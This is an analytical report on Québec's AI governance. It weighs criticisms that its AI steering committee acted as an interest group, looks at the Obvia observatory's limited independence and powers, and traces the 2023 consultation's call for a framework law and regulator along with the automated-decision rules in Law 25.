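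Some recipients promoted responsible AI on their own initiative. Creative Destruction Lab asked start-ups applying to its programme about the risks of their AI, and Mila advised companies on responsible AI. The Conseil found only one responsible AI initiative for industry at IVADO, which might not repeat it. The Conseil raised the possibility of making responsible AI a condition of public investment, and noted that no government had yet done so. It thought such a condition would need a clear governance framework, with principles that every organisation in the field could put into practice.

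## Did the arrangement give Québec independent scrutiny of AI?

The arrangement gave Québec only limited independent scrutiny of AI. The observatory paid researchers to study what AI does to people, but neither it nor the Chief Scientist could inspect an AI system or stop anyone from using one. Two early criticisms were each partly right. In March 2019 Lomazzi and colleagues argued that Québec was using consultation and observation instead of law. A year later Colleret and Gingras argued that the steering committee had acted like an interest group.

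### The network around the committee

Colleret and Gingras searched online for everyone who, in September 2019, sat on the boards of Québec's main AI organisations or on the councils advising governments about AI. They found 88 people across Mila, IVADO and IVADO Labs, Scale AI, the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab, the steering committee, a federal advisory council and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. They then used network software to link any two people who served on the same body, and counted each person's links.

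Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director, had links to 77 of the 88. Hélène Desmarais, who chaired the board of IVADO Labs and co-chaired Scale AI, and Martha Crago, McGill's vice-principal for research, had the next most, with 43 each. Eight of the ten best-connected people had taken part in the steering committee. Six of the committee's participants had posts at Mila: Bengio, Boivin, who chaired its board, and four others who were board members or its secretary.

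From this, Colleret and Gingras concluded that the committee seemed to behave "more like an interest group than an impartial panel of experts". It had told the government to guarantee Mila's rise and to keep supporting IVADO and Scale AI, which its own participants helped run.

The map is weak evidence for this. It links two people if they sat on the same body, whether or not one influenced the other, and Bengio's score is so high because he had a role in every organisation on the map. Colleret and Gingras also mapped only bodies that promote AI, carry out AI research or advise on it, many of them founded by the same few universities, so they were likely to find a close-knit group. They left out the FRQ and the observatory. The map is from 2019 and their list of participants' posts is from June 2020, but the committee reported in May 2018, so some people may have taken up their posts afterwards.

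The evidence of a conflict of interest is much stronger for Boivin because the dates are clear. He became chair of Mila's board in July 2017, two months after the government announced the committee he co-chaired and ten months before that committee recommended $80 million for Mila. His co-chair, Breton, ran one of the universities that founded Mila. Colleret and Gingras said that none of this broke the law and described it as an "apparent" conflict of interest. The conflict of interest statute they cited is a federal law for public officials, so it is little help in deciding what members of a provincial advisory committee should have disclosed. The government was taking advice on Mila's funding from the chair of Mila's board, though he and Breton may well have believed that Mila was the best use of the money.

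Colleret and Gingras overstated the conflict of interest when they wrote that the committee's advice directly benefited every member except the two deputy ministers. Their own list includes three other members, from the Caisse de dépôt, Stingray and the sensor company LeddarTech, with no post at any of the organisations the committee wanted to fund. Colleret and Gingras also expected AI to disappoint as nanotechnology had, which has not happened, but their point about who advised the government doesn't depend on that forecast.

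In a brief reply in October 2023, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec acknowledged that some people had criticised the concentration of money in a few organisations. It argued that this concentration had produced organisations that understood every stage of AI, from research to product, and that had brought researchers and companies together. That is plausible, although the Conseil conceded in the same paper that there was little information for measuring the economic returns precisely. The Conseil defended how the money was spent but didn't address whether the people who recommended the spending should have been running the organisations that received it.

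Outside researchers also could not check how IVADO Labs and Scale AI, two of the largest recipients of public AI money, were using it. Colleret and Gingras found Mila's financial reports in the federal corporate registry, but none from IVADO Labs or Scale AI. Québec's economy ministry had copies of the missing reports but refused an access to information request for them, saying they contained the organisations' "strategic commercial information".

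### Ethics in place of law

Lomazzi and colleagues asked whether the talk of AI ethics was a "show de boucane", a smoke show. They complained that consultations and observatories drew attention away from the laws, rules and standards that companies would have to follow, though they did not object to ethical reflection as such. Public distrust can slow investment in a new industry, so promoters of AI had a reason to reassure taxpayers and investors until the government made rules. A reputation for ethics would also help Montréal attract talent and give its companies a selling point abroad. Companies testing AI in the public sector did not have to share the data they collected, even though that data could have helped the government write those rules.

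Their best quotation came from Christine Saint-Pierre, a former minister of international relations, who said the observatory would "rassurer la population" (reassure the public) about future uses of AI. A government that has already decided an observatory's findings will be reassuring isn't expecting much scrutiny from it. But Saint-Pierre's ministry sponsored the separate world AI organisation, while the economy ministry worked with the FRQ on the observatory. Her remark is evidence of how one minister saw the project, not of what the FRQ asked researchers to do. Fitzgibbon's later argument that responsible AI would help the public accept the technology suggests that she was not alone in her view.

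It is harder to show that observation took the place of law. Lomazzi and colleagues did not identify any bill that the government dropped or delayed because it had an observatory, and a province can have both an observatory and a law. But they were right that Québec had no law designed for AI and that funding was advancing faster than regulation. The government's own advisers later came close to agreeing. In *Prêt pour l'IA*, the Conseil's final report on a public consultation, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy (2024) wrote that the laissez-faire approach of recent years had done harm, and gave disinformation, discrimination and surveillance as examples.

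### Did it help to put the observatory elsewhere?

The observatory's placement outside Mila partly answers the charge about the committee. Its funding came through the FRQ, whose head was not on the committee, and its leadership came from Université Laval, which had not founded Mila. Langlois, the first director, worked on ethics and industrial relations, and her career did not depend on Mila's success. If the committee had placed the work on responsible AI inside Mila, researchers studying the harms of AI would have answered to people whose main job was to develop it.

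The separation was far from complete. The four institutions behind Mila were partners in the observatory and were due to take turns leading it. Its list of members and partners also included Mila, IVADO and several AI companies. Laval also belonged to the Scale AI consortium, according to Colleret and Gingras.

Colleret and Gingras also wrote about Element AI, a start-up co-founded by Bengio and one of the observatory's partners. In September 2019 the Québec government and the Caisse de dépôt agreed to put about $132 million into the company, which had registered lobbyists in Québec. About a month later it held a cocktail party for politicians at the National Assembly, with an ice cream bar and a ping-pong tournament. Two ministers attended, including Fitzgibbon. Colleret and Gingras took their description of the invitation from the observatory's promotional brochure. A body that studies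 AI companies should probably not advertise their parties for legislators, even though passing on an invitation is not an endorsement.

None of this affects IRIS's criticism, because even a completely independent observatory at Laval would have had no more legal power than one at Mila.

### What the observatory has done since

Obvia dates its founding to 2019, when the work began. It now has 23 member institutions, about half of them colleges, so it reaches well beyond the four Montréal institutions that dominated the committee. It funds research teams and gives scholarships. According to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, Obvia does some of its research with partners outside the universities, for example in the agri-food sector, though advising companies is not its main purpose.

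In 2023 the FRQ renewed the observatory's mandate for five years, which should carry it into 2028. The renewal shows that the FRQ was satisfied, but the FRQ had also come up with the idea for the observatory and paid for it, so it was judging its own project. Obvia mentions no outside evaluation in its account of its history. A useful evaluation would look for cases in which a ministry, hospital or company changed or abandoned an AI system because of the observatory's research, which counts of teams, partners and scholarships don't show.

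The observatory's stated aims have been in tension since the start. Obvia wants to put the common good, humans and the biosphere at the centre of new technologies, but it also says it was created partly "to support the Quebec ecosystem in the development of AI".

### Quirion and the 2023 consultation

The 2023 consultation, which the Conseil ran for the government, involved nearly 250 experts, more than 420 written contributions and a public forum of about 1,500 people. CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed as member of an expert committee on AI* (2023) lists Quirion among the leaders of the expert groups, along with CIRANO's head and Julien Billot, the head of Scale AI.

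Quirion's group dealt with public investment in AI research, not regulation, according to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre des investissements en recherche et dans le secteur privé*, a file of notes from the consultation. He led the group with Billot and Luc Vinet, the head of IVADO. They held a workshop at the FRQ's Montréal office on 27 June 2023. The 18 people they consulted included three FRQ executives, an adviser from IVADO, and researchers or managers from IBM and Google. None of them came from a union, a consumer group or the privacy regulator.

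Participants suggested that the province spend more on AI research, value the social sciences and humanities more highly, and do more to help researchers work across disciplines. They also pointed out that "responsible" AI still had no precise definition, five years after the committee had made it one of its five orientations. Some warned that too much regulation could hold back innovation.

The suggestions were sensible, and planning research funding without asking the main funder would be odd. But this was the same kind of overlap that Colleret and Gingras had criticised in the steering committee. The heads of a funding agency and two publicly funded AI organisations led a discussion of public funding for AI research, and the group supported increasing it. Quirion, who had not been part of such an arrangement in 2018, was one of the leaders in 2023.

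### What *Prêt pour l'IA* recommended

The consultation as a whole went much further than Quirion's group. In January 2024 Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy set out 12 priority recommendations, and the first was a framework law on AI covering public bodies, companies and individuals. The rules would depend on the risk of each use:

- Unacceptable uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour or manipulating children, would be illegal.
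- High-risk uses, such as biometric identification in health care, would come under binding rules.
- Limited-risk uses, such as customer service chatbots, would have to meet basic standards of transparency.
- Uses with little or no risk, such as restaurant booking tools, would need no special controls.

They added that the most powerful general-purpose models might need their own rules, because a single use isn't enough to classify them.

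The second recommendation was for an authority independent of the executive to apply the law. It would carry out inspections, handle complaints, certify systems, impose administrative penalties and draft regulations. The observatory and the Chief Scientist have never had these powers. One suggested model was the Autorité des marchés financiers, Québec's financial regulator. Participants in the Montréal Declaration's workshops had already asked in 2018 for legal provisions and independent bodies to manage AI.

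Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy did not propose giving these powers to the observatory. Their list of bodies that could share in governing AI includes the privacy regulator, the human rights commission and the province's auditor general, but not the observatory or the FRQ. They named the observatory among the institutions that could supply knowledge, tools and methods. They also recommended significant new money for research on AI's safety and effects on society. This division of labour is sensible because regulators need research, and companies may be less willing to cooperate with researchers who can fine them.

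The report is also evidence against the strongest version of the interest-group argument. The Conseil exists to promote innovation and had just absorbed Forum IA Québec, yet it called for a law and a regulator with penalties. Bengio, the best-connected person on the 2019 map, had signed a call in March 2023 to pause the development of advanced AI for at least six months. People with a stake in an industry can come to support regulating it, though here they did so years after the main funding decisions.

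### The rules Québec has adopted

Québec's most important binding rule on AI so far is part of Law 25, the province's 2021 reform of its privacy legislation. Since September 2023, an organisation that uses personal information to make a fully automated decision about someone has had to tell that person. If the person asks, it must also give the main reasons for the decision, and it must let them put their case to an employee who can review it. The Commission d'accès à l'information, the privacy regulator, can investigate companies, order changes and impose administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

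This scrutiny has legal force but covers only part of the problem. The rule on automated decisions does not apply if an employee makes the final decision, even if that employee nearly always follows the software's advice. Privacy law also does not address most of the harm that AI could do to jobs or elections.

In June 2024, the government adopted a statement of principles on the responsible use of AI by public bodies, through a ministerial order. The ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's plan for AI in public administration, *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (2025), would also require public bodies to disclose when they use AI in services to citizens. The ministry also planned a directive on automated decisions and a tool for assessing the risks of AI systems. These were still plans in 2025, and they did not extend to private companies. The ministry intended to keep studying a wider legal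 framework and to propose changes to Québec's laws "si requis" (if required). That was a much weaker commitment than the framework law that Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy had wanted the government to start on without delay.

It is difficult to trace any of these rules to the observatory. The ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique wrote that its measures reflected the needs of public bodies, the recommendations in *Prêt pour l'IA* and good practice outside Québec. The observatory may have influenced the measures indirectly through *Prêt pour l'IA*, since Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy credited it with documenting the effects of digital technology on society. But they gave a more specific role to the Montréal Declaration, which most participants wanted to use as a basis for the new framework, with legal force for some of its principles. The FRQ had also helped to start the work on the declaration,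 a year before it launched the observatory.
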